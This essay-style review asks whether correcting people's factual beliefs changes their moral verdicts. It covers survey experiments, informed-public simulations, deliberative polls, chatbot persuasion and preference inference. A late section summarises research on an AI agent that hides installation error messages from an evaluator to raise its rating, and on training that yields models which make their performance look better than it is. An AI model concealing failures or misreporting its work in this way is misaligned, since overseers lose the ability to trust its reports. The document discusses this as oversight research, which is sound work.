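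The effects differed by party. With the two samples combined, the figures moved Republicans' beliefs by 0.43 standard deviations and their policy views by 0.16, so policy views moved nearly 0.4 standard deviations for each standard deviation in belief. Democrats' beliefs moved by 0.22, and their policy views did not become more favourable, perhaps because they were favourable already. The facts were less welcome to Republicans but changed their views more, which counts against the idea that partisans simply reject unwelcome facts.

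The belief measure is not purely factual, because it includes agreement that there are "too many" immigrants. People can agree with that because they are wrong about the number or because they want fewer immigrants whatever the number is. Participants also received all five facts at once, so it is unclear which ones mattered. Mechanical Turk workers who saw the facts offered a pro-immigrant charity 42 cents more of a possible $10 prize, a rise of 36 per cent, but the other sample showed no reliable increase. Neither sample was more likely to sign a petition for more green cards.

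Grigorieff and colleagues also analysed an experiment in the 2010 and 2014 Transatlantic Trends Surveys, in which some respondents were told only what share of their country's population were immigrants. This made both Americans and people in the other countries less likely to say there were too many immigrants, but no less worried about immigration and no more willing to let immigrants stay. The number alone evidently changed how people described the situation but not what they thought governments should do about it.

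Facts about what immigrants are like and facts about their number do not differ sharply in their effect on verdicts. In Grigorieff and colleagues' main surveys, the wider set of facts also did not reliably change the average participant's policy views, though it did change the views of people who had been most opposed. Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026), in *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, corrected Americans' beliefs about just one characteristic, Mexican immigrants' use of welfare, and again found only a muted effect on attitudes. Most earlier corrections had done no better, according to the working paper.

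In their paper's subtitle, Rovelo and colleagues blame motivated reasoning and shifting goalposts. A person shifts the goalposts if he objects that immigrants claim welfare, learns that fewer do than he thought, and then objects that they take jobs. But he may have had both objections from the start. This would also explain why presenting five facts at once had more effect than presenting one, since the five facts answered several objections.

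A different approach is to tell people how hard it is to immigrate legally. *Immigration is difficult*, a study of this approach, found widespread ignorance of the process across political groups and concluded that explaining it is more promising than disputing beliefs about immigrants' numbers or effects. It might work because someone who condemns people for entering illegally may assume that they could have waited their turn, when many of them had no such option. Once he learns this, he can judge them less harshly and still believe that people should wait their turn.

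### Why some people are gay

Americans who think that people are born gay are more likely to support gay rights than those who think being gay is a choice or a result of upbringing. Turiel and his colleagues found a similar pattern among students. Campaigners on both sides have assumed that the belief supports the verdict, so they have argued about the science.

A correlation like this can exist even if nobody's verdict depends on the belief. In a hypothetical town of 100 liberals and 100 conservatives, 70 of the liberals and 30 of the conservatives believe that people are born gay. Gay marriage is supported by 80 per cent of the liberals and 40 per cent of the conservatives, and within each group, people who hold the belief are as likely to support it as people who don't.

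| | Liberal supporters | Conservative supporters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 people who believe it | 56 of 70 | 12 of 30 | 68 |
| The 100 people who do not | 24 of 30 | 28 of 70 | 52 |

The believers are 16 points more supportive, but changing a liberal's or a conservative's mind about the science would not change his view of marriage. The gap comes entirely from politics, which affects both the belief and the verdict. The verdict can also produce the belief directly. In *Left-right disagreement over whether people are born gay* (LSE, 2016), the political scientist Elizabeth Suhay argues that liberals accepted new evidence that sexual orientation is innate because it justified their support for gay rights, while conservatives were more likely to reject it because it undermined their opposition.

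To separate these possibilities, Suhay and Jeremiah Garretson ran an experiment with a large, representative sample of US citizens, which they published in 2018. American University's *Elizabeth Suhay's New Research Examines Attitudes on Gay Rights* describes how one group read that sexual orientation comes from biology, another read that it comes from upbringing and personal choices, and a third read nothing on the subject. The information changed some people's beliefs about the origins of sexual orientation, though liberals were more easily convinced by the biological account and conservatives by the one based on upbringing and choice. It did not change participants' attitudes towards civil rights policies such as gay marriage, their feelings towards gay people or their views on whether homosexuality is morally acceptable.

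Unlike most surveys about immigration, this one asked directly for a moral verdict. But the beliefs moved only somewhat, which weakens the evidence that the verdicts did not depend on them. The experiment also used one-sided evidence to persuade people, since the two accounts cannot both be the whole truth. Research has found biological influences on sexual orientation but has not settled exactly how it develops.

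*Is Essentialism Essential?*, a later experiment, targeted several beliefs about sexual orientation, including how much you can infer about a person from it. Participants' beliefs shifted in every group, but their support for gay and lesbian civil rights did not change. Prejudice fell slightly, with no overall difference between the groups. Most of the decrease seemed to occur in the two groups whose materials addressed beliefs about sexual orientation as a social construct, but the researchers noticed this only when they re-examined the data.

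It isn't surprising that the origin of sexual orientation matters so little. Getting from "people are born gay" to "gay sex is permissible" requires a principle such as "it is never wrong to follow an inborn desire", which few people believe. A conservative Christian can say that everyone is born with some inclination to sin and has a duty to resist it. A liberal who thinks that gay relationships harm nobody would think so just as firmly if people chose their orientation, much as he defends freedom of religion even though people can change their religion. Neither view depends on the science, though either person may cite it when it is convenient.

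### What Saudi men think about women working

A person can also be mistaken about what the majority thinks. If enough people make the same mistake, a society can appear to have a consensus it lacks. Psychologists call it *pluralistic ignorance* when most members of a group privately reject a view but go along with it because each believes the others hold it.

In Saudi Arabia, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020, *Misperceived Social Norms*) found that the vast majority of the young married men they surveyed privately supported letting women work outside the home, but substantially underestimated how many similar men agreed. When the researchers told a randomly chosen group of the men the true level of support, those men became more willing to sign their wives up for a job-matching service, at some cost to themselves. Four months later, according to the 2018 working paper, their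 wives were more likely to have applied and interviewed for a job outside the home.

Few of the other corrections have had such lasting effects on behavior. Yet the experiment did not need to change the men's moral verdicts, since most of them already thought it permissible for women to work. Some had presumably not acted on that verdict because they worried that other men would disapprove and that a working wife would damage the family's reputation. The survey result showed that this was less likely than they had feared. In a further experiment with a local company, Bursztyn and colleagues found that women were also more willing to take work outside the home when they learned how much support there was for it.

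The evidence that men underestimated support for women working is only as reliable as the survey that measured that support. If some men told the researchers what they thought sounded modern, real support was lower than the figure the other men heard. The wives' job applications don't show whether the figure was accurate, because men who believed an inflated figure would have encouraged their wives too. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely confirmed that people underestimate support for women working, but the pattern was markedly different for questions about the effect on the family. A man who wrongly thinks his neighbours object to women working may still be right that they worry about working mothers.

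### What political opponents want

Americans of both parties exaggerate how many of their opponents approve of political violence. More in Common's *Attitudes towards political violence in the United States* reports that 3.5 per cent of Democrats and 2.4 per cent of Republicans supported someone who threw rocks at an opposing protester, while roughly four in ten on each side believed that members of the other party would support it. More in Common, a group that studies political division, calls this an exaggeration of more than tenfold, but the figures measure different things. Four in ten is the share of people who held the belief, and someone can believe that members of the other party would support rock-throwing without thinking that 40 per cent of them would. The size of the error therefore depends on how the question is asked, though its direction is clear enough.

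In *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans’ support for partisan violence*, Mernyk, Pink and colleagues (2022) argued that these exaggerated metaperceptions, or beliefs about what others think, are a major cause of people's own support for violence. Their four studies, which had 4,741 participants in total according to the preprint, included experiments as well as surveys that followed people over time. Participants who learned how little the other side actually supported violence became less supportive of it themselves. In *Correcting Exaggerated Meta-Perceptions Reduces American Legislators’ Support for Undemocratic Practices*, Druckman, Kang and colleagues reported a similar effect on elected politicians' support for breaking democratic rules.

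Self-defence is the obvious link between such a belief and the verdict. Most people think violence is more acceptable against someone who is about to use it, so a Republican who expects Democrats to attack has an excuse for violence, and he loses it when he learns that very few of them would attack. Conformity is a less likely explanation here than in Saudi Arabia, since partisans seldom want to fit in with the other party.

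Later studies have made the effect look less dependable. *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support* (Druckman, 2023) found that corrections had no effect when participants also received competing information. Outside an experiment, people nearly always receive competing information. For example, someone who reads a reassuring survey may later watch footage of a riot.

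*Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective* reports a meta-analysis of 67 statistical tests from 12 studies, which found the existing evidence weak. In new experiments with 2,846 people, corrections changed what Americans believed about the other party's demographics, policy views and support for undemocratic practices, but had no consistent effect on participants' hostility to that party or their own support for violence and undemocratic practices.

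The researchers also found that people's beliefs about their opponents fluctuated over time. For many people, the ordinary change over a month would be much larger than the effect of any correction. The researchers took this as a sign that the beliefs are weakly held and unlikely to cause much hostility. It could also mean that people have no stable way of turning their impressions into percentages. A woman who guesses 30 per cent in May and 50 per cent in June may have been equally afraid of the other party in both months.

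The strongest evidence for corrections comes from a trial that Voelkel (2024) and a large team published in *Science*. It compared 25 short treatments meant to strengthen Americans' commitment to democracy. In an early report of the results, ten significantly reduced support for undemocratic practices or partisan violence, and five of those ten corrected misperceptions of the other party. But a treatment that shows people how reasonable their opponents are may work partly by making them like their opponents more, not only by correcting a figure.

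These studies suggest that corrections can slightly reduce support for violence when nothing contradicts them, but that the reduction is easily lost. There is also no mistaken consensus to overturn here, because nearly everyone in both parties already declines to support a rock-thrower, according to More in Common's figures.

### Correction or conformity

When someone changes a verdict after learning what other people do or think, they may have corrected a premise or merely joined the majority. *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs* (Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence on this, from six studies with 2,671 participants. Participants read short stories about everyday acts such as talking in a library, cheating on a test, stealing a colleague's lunch or wearing socks with sandals. They rated each act on several scales from 0 to 100,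 answered some trivia questions, and then read the stories again. This time some learned that 20 per cent of the people in the story were doing the act, and others that 80 per cent were, before they all rated the acts again.

Five of the studies measured this change. The table shows how much more the ratings rose among people who read 80 per cent than among those who read 20 per cent.

| Rating | Difference across the five studies |
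|---|---|
| Whether other people approve of the act, or think one should do it | 24 to 30 points |
| How moral other people think the act is | 15 to 21 points |
| How moral the participant thinks it is | 1 to 6 points |

Participants readily inferred that other people approved of a common act, but their own moral verdicts changed little. For each point they raised their estimate of other people's approval, their own verdict moved by about 0.05 to 0.24 points. Deutchman and colleagues pooled the studies and found that learning an act was common had no detectable effect on personal verdicts, while learning it was rare made them very slightly harsher. Participants gave all these ratings in one sitting, so the studies do not show whether these small changes lasted.

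The experiment also did not strictly correct anything, because the percentages described invented groups of people and nobody already had false beliefs about them. It is better evidence of how people use such information than of what happens when they discover a mistake.

Participants' personal verdicts changed only slightly, most for conventions, such as keeping quiet in a library, and less for fairness. When participants learned that most people in the story did something harmful, such as stealing a colleague's lunch, they judged it, if anything, slightly less moral than before.

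People may treat how common an act is as relevant to judging some acts but not others. That would explain this pattern better than simple conformity, which would not predict it because a person who only wants to agree with the majority has as much reason to agree about theft as about talking. Talking in a library is rude largely because the other readers expect silence, so it may not be rude at all if most of them are talking. Stealing a colleague's lunch leaves them hungry however many people steal lunches. Cheating falls in between, because it gives an unfair advantage over honest students, but a smaller one if nearly everybody cheats.

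Other people's opinions can also be evidence. A man who has never thought about organ donation and learns that most doctors approve of a particular donation practice may reasonably suspect that they know something he doesn't, and change his verdict for that reason. A man who changes his verdict to avoid standing out is not treating other people's opinions as evidence, even if the figure he read is accurate.

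The Saudi experiment mostly reduced the effect of men's conformity to a majority that did not exist, but it may have done so by encouraging them to conform to the actual majority. Some of the men may have been glad to act at last on their own view. Others may have copied what they now took to be the usual practice, and would have kept their wives at home if the survey had come out the other way. The average effect on job applications does not show which group was larger. Suhay's advice to campaigners raises the same difficulty. After finding that the science of sexual orientation did not change attitudes, she recommended telling people that members of their own peer group support gay rights. Such a message can be true and can change minds without correcting any belief about gay people.

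Researchers could separate these explanations by varying the majority's reasons as well as its size. Suppose a villager in 1600 is unsure whether to burn a woman for sorcery and learns that four-fifths of the village are in favour. He then learns that they are all relying on a story that one neighbour has admitted making up. He should now disregard their agreement if he had treated it as evidence of her guilt, but he is conforming if he still wants to burn her because most of the village does.

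## Working out what people would judge if they had the facts right

The *informed verdict* of a person or a population is the verdict they would give if their relevant factual beliefs were accurate. A correction experiment shows what some people think after learning a few particular facts, but Thurgood Marshall's test concerned a whole public that knew the facts. No experiment can inform a whole country, so researchers have to estimate its informed verdict. They can compare well-informed people with badly informed ones, inform a sample and ask again, or infer the beliefs and values that would explain people's behavior.

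Scott Althaus's book *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003) quotes a more ambitious standard from Jane Mansbridge. She equated people's interests with the preferences they would have with perfect information, including the hindsight they would gain by living out each choice before making it. No study could come close to this standard, because nobody can live in the same country both with executions and without them. An informed verdict requires only that the relevant beliefs fit the evidence. Where the evidence is inconclusive, as it is on whether executions deter murder, the accurate belief is that nobody knows.

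### Simulating an informed public

In the 1990s Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter, and then Althaus, used ordinary surveys to estimate what people would think if they were better informed. The survey needs a question about some policy, a short quiz about politics, and questions about age, income, education, sex and so on. The researcher fits a statistical model that predicts people's verdicts on the policy from their quiz scores and other characteristics, then sets everyone's quiz score to the highest value, leaves everything else unchanged, and averages the new predictions.

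With a single trait *X*, such as 1 for women and 0 for men, and knowledge *K* running from 0 to 1, the simplest version of the model is

approval = *a* + *bK* + *cX* + *dKX*

The last term is an interaction, which allows knowledge to affect women and men differently, even in opposite directions. Setting *K* to 1 for everyone gives a predicted approval of *a* + *b* for men and *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* for women. A real model has a separate *c* and *d* for every trait.

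Suppose that 60 per cent of a population know little about a policy and 70 per cent of them approve of it, while the other 40 per cent know a lot and 50 per cent of them approve. Observed approval is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 50 = 62 per cent. If the groups are otherwise alike, we can expect the first to answer like the second once it knows as much. Simulated approval is therefore 50 per cent, which is no longer a majority.

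Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, applied the method to policy questions in the American National Election Studies of 1988 and 1992. He concluded that opinion surveys often misrepresent the mix of voices in a society, because the public knows little on average and some social groups know much less than others.

The difficulty is the condition that the groups are otherwise alike. People who follow politics differ from people who don't in more ways than a survey records. They may be more curious, or less inclined to defer to authority, and these traits could affect their verdicts directly. Here are the same figures for 100 people, divided by a trait that the survey did not ask about:

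| | Know little | Know a lot |
|---|---|---|
| More deferential people who approve | 36 of 45 | 8 of 10 |
| Less deferential people who approve | 6 of 15 | 12 of 30 |
| All who approve | 42 of 60 | 20 of 40 |

Approval is 80 per cent among deferential people and 40 per cent among the rest, however much they know. Teaching everyone the facts would therefore leave overall approval at 62 per cent. A researcher who had measured deference would get that answer, but one who had not would report 50 per cent, because they would in effect have simulated a less deferential population rather than a better-informed one.

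Controlling for education and income removes only part of this problem, since two people with the same degree and salary can differ greatly in temperament. A better fit after adding knowledge to the model is not much reassurance either, because a model with dozens of interactions can pick up accidental patterns. One useful check is to replace the quiz score with something that has no plausible bearing on the verdict, such as the number of adults in the household, and see whether the fit seems to improve too.

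### Specific facts and specific people

Gilens (2001), in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, partly answered the objection. The usual quizzes measure general political knowledge, such as which party controls Congress, and someone who does well on them can still be wrong about whether crime is rising. Gilens looked at facts that bear on a particular policy, including the direction of the crime rate and the share of the federal budget that goes to foreign aid. He found that ignorance of such facts leads many Americans to political views they would not otherwise hold, and that measures of general knowledge do not adequately capture this effect.

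He also used randomised experiments, which rule out curiosity or deference as explanations for why people who read a fact end up with different views. His results show that information can have some of the effect the simulations attribute to it. They don't validate any particular simulation, because an experiment on one fact cannot reproduce the difference between knowing very little about politics and knowing a lot. The choice of fact also matters. In the experiments on the number of immigrants, giving people the correct figure did not make them more welcoming.

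Jasjeet Sekhon dealt with the problem of unmeasured traits differently, by following the same voters over time. In *The Varying Role of Voter Information Across Democratic Societies*, he describes the question that data can answer as how one voter, Jane, would have voted if she had been better informed. He looked for someone who resembled Jane at the start of an election campaign but then learned more than she did. In the United States, voters who became better informed differed from their matches in September, but the difference had disappeared by election day. In Mexico's 2000 election, it persisted. Sekhon attributes this to parties, campaigns and interest groups in established democracies, which give inattentive people enough cues to vote as if they had been paying attention.

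That finding may not carry over to moral verdicts. American voters choose between two serious candidates and have months of advertising to help them, but they get no such help in judging payments for kidneys. A person can also change their mind about the death penalty and still vote for the same party.

Sekhon also denies that anyone knows how to work out who would have won if *everyone* had been well informed. Politicians would make different promises to such an electorate and newspapers would print different stories, so the facts would change along with people's knowledge of them. This is less of a problem for questions like whether modified food is safe to eat, where the answer doesn't depend on how many people know it. It is more serious for verdicts on welfare, because a government facing better-informed voters might run the welfare system differently.

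Sekhon thinks that public opinion in established democracies is often mistaken, but that attentive and inattentive people share the mistakes. This limits every comparison between better- and worse-informed people, because a simulation that gives everyone the beliefs of the highest scorers cannot remove an error that the highest scorers also hold. The best-read inhabitants of a German town in 1600 included jurists and clergymen who had studied treatises on sorcery. A statistician who simulated a town where everyone had their learning would have found plenty of support for burning witches, possibly more than before.

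### Informing a sample and asking again

The pollster Bobby Duffy and the former council leader Harvey Cole used the most direct method in *Before and After* (2005). They asked British voters for their opinions on subjects such as the National Health Service, gave them a short factual quiz, showed them the correct answers, and then asked whether this had changed their opinions. About a fifth of those who had been wrong were prepared to change their views. People trusted figures from government sources somewhat less than other figures.

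A fifth is a substantial share, but people are poor judges of what has influenced them. Some will say a figure changed their mind because that seems gracious after failing a quiz, and others will deny it because they don't want to seem easily led. A correction experiment would have avoided this problem.

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the *deliberative poll*, which surveys people before and after they study an issue. The organisers interview a random sample of the population and invite its members to meet, usually for a weekend. Participants read briefing materials that are meant to be balanced, discuss the issue in small groups with a moderator, and question experts from different sides. They then answer the original questions again. If the sample is representative and the materials are fair, the new answers estimate what the public would think after learning about the issue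 and discussing it.

In *Knowledge and collective preferences*, Sturgis (2003) compared this method with the statistical one, using the same respondents for both. The estimates were broadly similar. Both methods indicated that political awareness strongly affects individual preferences, but that many of the changes cancel out. If knowledge turns one person in ten against a policy and another one in ten in favour, a fifth of the population has changed its mind but the totals are the same. The changes in collective opinion were therefore mostly modest, though substantial ones remained on a significant minority of issues.

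Sturgis treats the agreement as some support for both methods, and it is, because their best-known weaknesses are different. In a simulation, the effects of temperament can be mistaken for the effects of knowledge, which shouldn't be a problem for a poll that interviews the same people twice. But both methods could be wrong in the same direction. Well-educated participants tend to speak more confidently in discussions, and if the others adopt their view for that reason, the deliberative poll will move opinion towards the view of the well educated, just as the simulation does.

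*Measuring Learning in Informative Processes* sets out a simple model for separating what participants learn from how their group influences them. Let *P*₁ and *P*₂ be a participant's attitude before and after, *L* how much she truly learned, and *G*₁ the average starting attitude of the other people in her group. Then

*P*₂ − *P*₁ = γ₀ + γ₁*L* + γ₂(*P*₁ − *G*₁) + *w*

where the γs are numbers to estimate from the data and *w* covers everything else. γ₂ should be negative, since people tend to move towards their group. Suppose a woman starts at 80 on a scale of support for some policy, the rest of her group averages 60, and γ₂ is −0.2. She will move down by 0.2 × 20 = 4 points however little she learns. If each fact she learns also lowers her support by one point and she learns five, she ends at 71, and nearly half of the change came from her companions.

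Measured gains in knowledge often have a weaker effect on attitudes than researchers expect. This may be because learning is not what changes most participants' minds, but it may also be because a quiz is a poor measure of *L*, what someone truly learned. Someone who guesses an answer correctly on Friday and learns it on Saturday will show no gain on Sunday. With enough cases like this, the measured effect of learning will be too small even if learning caused all of the change in attitudes.

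### Conversations with chatbots

Deliberative polls are expensive, and they give every participant the same briefing, whatever that person's mistake is. A chatbot can respond to the reason each person gives. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people who believed in a conspiracy theory to explain why. A language model then generated counterarguments, using evidence that addressed each person's explanation. Their belief weakened and was still weaker two months later.

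This was surprising, because many psychologists had thought that people hold such theories to satisfy some emotional need and would not give them up in response to evidence. It also suggests that some of the belief changes in earlier correction experiments may have been small because the corrections were brief rather than because the participants were stubborn. But the experiment concerned factual beliefs, and someone who stops believing that the government staged an attack may still distrust the government as much as before.

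In a later, larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) examined what makes such conversations persuasive by having a range of language models argue with people about hundreds of political issues. The models were most persuasive when they filled their messages with facts and evidence. Tailoring the argument to the individual mattered less than the model's training and instructions. But the training and instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. One likely reason is that a model pressed to produce more evidence runs out of good evidence, and a reader can't check twenty claims in ten minutes.

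In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Chatbots are therefore powerful tools for changing verdicts, but their persuasiveness makes a changed verdict weaker evidence that someone has learned something. A donor may have given because the chatbot made a good case for the charity or because it was good at asking for money.

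Even a chatbot that says nothing false can leave people with a poor understanding of an issue. Suppose 50 per cent of a sample approve of the death penalty. Half the sample then talks to a model instructed to defend it, and the other half to a model instructed to attack it. Approval rises to 60 per cent in the first group and falls to 40 per cent in the second. Both models could have done this using only true statements, by leaving out whatever would have helped the other side. But the two groups came from the same population, which can have only one informed verdict, so at least one of these figures doesn't reflect it.

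Costello and colleagues were justified in arguing only one side, since good evidence showed that the theories were false. The same would be true of a chatbot that told people how many innocent prisoners had left death row, but not of one that argued one side of the death penalty debate as a whole. A fairer study would give the model the relevant evidence from both sides, check its claims, and measure which factual beliefs changed. It would also vary the model's instructions to test whether people's conclusions depend on those instructions rather than on the evidence.

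### Inferring values and beliefs together

Sometimes researchers can't give people the facts and ask them again, because the people lived long ago or left only a record of what they did. Their behaviour is still some evidence of both their values and their beliefs. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) shows how a computer can infer the two together. Earlier methods for learning preferences from choices mostly assumed that people do what is best for them, apart from random errors. If a man smokes every day but wishes he could quit, such a method would infer that he likes smoking.

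Their method applies Bayes's rule to every combination of values and beliefs at once:

P(values, beliefs | choices) ∝ P(choices | values, beliefs) × P(values, beliefs)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The last factor is the *prior*, which is how probable the combination was before anyone observed the choices. The factor before it is the probability that someone with those values and beliefs would choose as this person did. To calculate it, Evans and colleagues assume that people usually choose what they expect to be best. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to *e* raised to the power α × (the option's expected value). When α is zero, people choose at random, and the larger it is, the more reliably they choose the option they expect to be best. The full model also allows for temptation, which is how it would handle the smoker.

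In one example, a person takes a long route to a vegetarian cafe. Perhaps she wants to avoid a doughnut shop. But if there is also a noodle shop on that route, and it is closed, she may have set out for noodles without knowing that. Under the model, this explanation is plausible if she liked noodles a lot and was confident that the shop was open. If she knew it was closed, her route shows nothing about whether she likes noodles. What a choice reveals about someone's values therefore depends on what they believed when they made it.

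The same reasoning applies to a ban. Suppose men and women in a spa town bathe together in a hot spring, and the town will vote on whether to forbid it. The water is harmless. Some residents dislike mixed bathing, some don't object to it but believe the water kills people, and the rest neither dislike it nor think it dangerous. The ban is better than no ban by 2.2 units of value for the first two groups, and worse by the same amount for the third. With α set at 1, residents in the first two groups vote for the ban with probability 1/(1 + *e*^−2.2), or about 0.9, and the others with probability of about 0.1.

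Suppose 30 per cent of residents belong to the first group, 20 per cent to the second and 50 per cent to the third. Multiplying each share by the probability that a member of that group votes for the ban gives 0.27, 0.18 and 0.05, so half the town supports it. Dividing each of these numbers by 0.5 gives the chance that a particular supporter belongs to each group.

| | Dislikes mixed bathing | Believes the water kills | Neither |
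|---|---|---|---|
| Before the vote | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| After she votes for the ban | 54% | 36% | 10% |
| After she also accepts mixed bathing in tap water | 12% | 69% | 19% |

Her vote makes it much less likely that she belongs to the third group. It doesn't help at all to distinguish dislike from the false belief, which were 3 to 2 before the vote and are 3 to 2 after it, since both lead to the same vote. What helps is a case where they would lead to different choices. If she has no objection when the town opens a mixed pool of ordinary tap water, the false belief becomes by far the best explanation. (The calculation assumes that members of the second and third groups each accept the pool with a probability of 0.9, and members of the first with a probability of 0.1.)

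The estimate can also be used to work out the town's informed verdict. If everyone learned that the water was harmless, the second group would vote like the third, and support for the ban would fall from 50 to 34 per cent. If instead only 20 per cent had disliked mixed bathing and 30 per cent had believed the water deadly, the vote would have been the same, but informed support would have been 26 per cent. To work out informed support, someone who knows only the result of the vote therefore needs other evidence of how many people disliked mixed bathing and how many believed the water deadly.

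Evans and colleagues tested their model by asking people to explain the same walks to restaurants, and the model's explanations resembled the ones people gave. This is a sensible test for an everyday situation, but it shows only that the model's explanations of behaviour are similar to people's, which could all rest on the same unsupported assumption.

### Why behaviour alone does not settle the question

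Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that some such assumption is unavoidable. One of their examples is a hand of poker. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is very unlikely, but he has been betting as if he had them. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win his money and have worked out that she probably has the better hand. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and believe from his confident manner that he will. The two aims are opposites in this hand, but each would lead her to call, given the belief that goes with it.

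Their general argument divides a person into a *reward function*, which says how much she values each outcome, and a *planner*, which covers everything that turns those values into behaviour, including her beliefs, her reasoning and her mistakes. Her *policy* is what she does in every possible situation. If *R* is the reward function, *p* the planner and π the policy, the two parts explain her behaviour whenever

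*p*(*R*) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy and any reward function, some planner satisfies this equation. Their one-line proof uses a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward function is. For the woman in the spa town, this planner produces her actual behaviour whether she hates mixed bathing, loves it, or cares only about something unrelated, such as stamps.

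More observation does not help, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows what the person being observed would do in every situation. That includes how she would vote on the tap-water pool, what she would say in a stipulation test, and how she would respond to a leaflet about the water. The result also applies to correction experiments, because someone could always claim that the leaflet changed her values, not her beliefs.

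An observer who has no idea which reward function is right can also do great damage by acting on a guess. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result that, whatever an assistant does, its conduct is at least half as bad as the worst it could have done by some possible set of human values.

Choosing the simplest explanation that fits her behaviour doesn't reliably rule out the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the planner and the reward function, and some absurd explanations are very simple by this measure. If we say that she values doing whatever she does, the program needs only her policy and a few extra instructions. Reversing both parts of a sensible explanation also makes the program only slightly longer. Suppose she wants to save lives and votes for what she thinks will save them. We can instead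 describe her as wanting people to die and consistently picking the option she thinks will do the least for that aim. Her behaviour is the same under both descriptions.

They also argue that the explanation most of us would accept is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to include all of people's particular biases. For instance, an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account of how someone's preferences lead to choices would have to specify by how much. They support this conjecture with arguments but do not prove it. The measure of simplicity also depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the sensible explanation was the shortest, but one would first need to know which explanation was sensible.

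We can still know why the woman voted for the ban, but we know it partly because of things we assumed before observing her. In the spa calculation, we assumed that she tends to choose what she believes will serve her values, that she would dislike mixed bathing in tap water as much as in spring water, and that few people want their neighbours dead. Given those assumptions, we can tell from her choices whether she voted out of dislike or a false belief. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour and which values people are likely to have. They note that people evidently share many of these assumptions, since people often agree when they judge each other irrational.

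Another possibility is to look at how someone reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann write out two versions of Alice as short computer programs. In one, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Anyone who could read the program would know which Alice was playing, provided that labels such as "cards" meant what they appear to mean. They may not, and nobody can read a voter's brain the way they could read a program.

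The same framework can also describe what is wrong with some persuasion. An advertisement that tells you a coat is waterproof helps you get what you already want. A manipulative one leads you to buy a coat that does you no good, and a naive observer of your purchases would conclude that you wanted it all along. Armstrong and Mindermann say that someone *overrides* your values if they put you in a situation where your behaviour serves those values badly. By that standard, a chatbot overrides the residents' values if it talks the spa town into a ban with a false story about the water, but not if it corrects the story. But we need a prior view of what the residents value to apply the standard, so we can't also use it to discover their values. The standard is also very demanding. Because it has no neutral starting point, merely failing to help someone become perfectly rational also counts as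 overriding their values.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Developers of language models run into a version of this problem when they train a model on human ratings. They use the ratings as evidence of what people value, but the ratings also depend on what evaluators believe the model did, and evaluators often can't see everything it did. Lang and colleagues (2024) study what goes wrong as a result in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In one example, an AI agent installs software and the evaluator sees only a log. Because the agent can hide error messages, an empty log might mean that nothing went wrong or that the agent concealed a failure.

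Lang and colleagues represent the evaluator's guesses as probabilities. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she values a successful installation at 1 and a failed one at −1, and thinks that one empty log in ten conceals a failure. She will rate an empty log at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 and a visible failure at −1. An agent that has failed can therefore raise its rating from −1 to 0.8 by hiding the error. Lang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training on such ratings produces a model that makes its performance look better than it is, puts unnecessary effort into making a good impression, or does both.

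A developer who assumes that the evaluator sees everything will notice that she gives concealed failures the same rating as successes, and conclude that she doesn't mind them. One who knows about her one-in-ten suspicion can do better. If *x* is the value she places on a success and *y* the value she places on a concealed failure, the rating shows that

0.9*x* + 0.1*y* = 0.8

This equation has many solutions, including the mistaken one in which both values are 0.8. The developer needs a further assumption, such as that the evaluator minds a failure equally whether or not she can see it. Then *y* is −1, like the visible failure, and *x* is 1. Lang and colleagues find more generally that when the developer knows what evaluators believe, the evaluators' feedback sometimes determines their values completely, but in other realistic cases more than one set of values still fits.

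An evaluator can misjudge a model's answer to a moral question even when she can read every word of it, because she may be mistaken about the world instead of the model. If she believes that sorcery kills, she will give a low rating to a model that advises acquitting a woman accused of witchcraft. A developer who takes that rating at face value will conclude that she approves of burning innocent women.

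In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Leon Lang and Patrick Forré proposed modeling what evaluators believe and using that model to interpret their ratings. Nobody can write down all of a person's beliefs, but they show that a less exact model can work if it is flexible enough to cover the true one. They also tentatively suggest that developers might extract evaluators' beliefs from the internal workings of large AI models, which have learned a good deal about how people think. This would require those models to represent human mistakes as well as human knowledge.

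People's beliefs also change while others are observing them. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study how to infer the preferences of someone who starts out choosing badly and improves with experience. They prove that an observer's method will work under some assumptions about how she learns, and that no method can work under others. If the residents of the spa town voted every year and gradually discovered that nobody had died in the water, their later votes would be a better guide to their values than their first. But this depends on experience correcting the mistake. German courts tried people for sorcery for generations, and each confession under torture looked like further evidence that sorcery was real.

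## Whether a verdict corrected on the facts is a better moral judgement

Suppose a voter condemns a policy because she thinks it poisons people, then learns that it does not and withdraws her verdict. Anyone who shares her principle will think she now has the right answer. It is less obvious that she has become a better judge of right and wrong, since someone may only have told her a fact she did not know.

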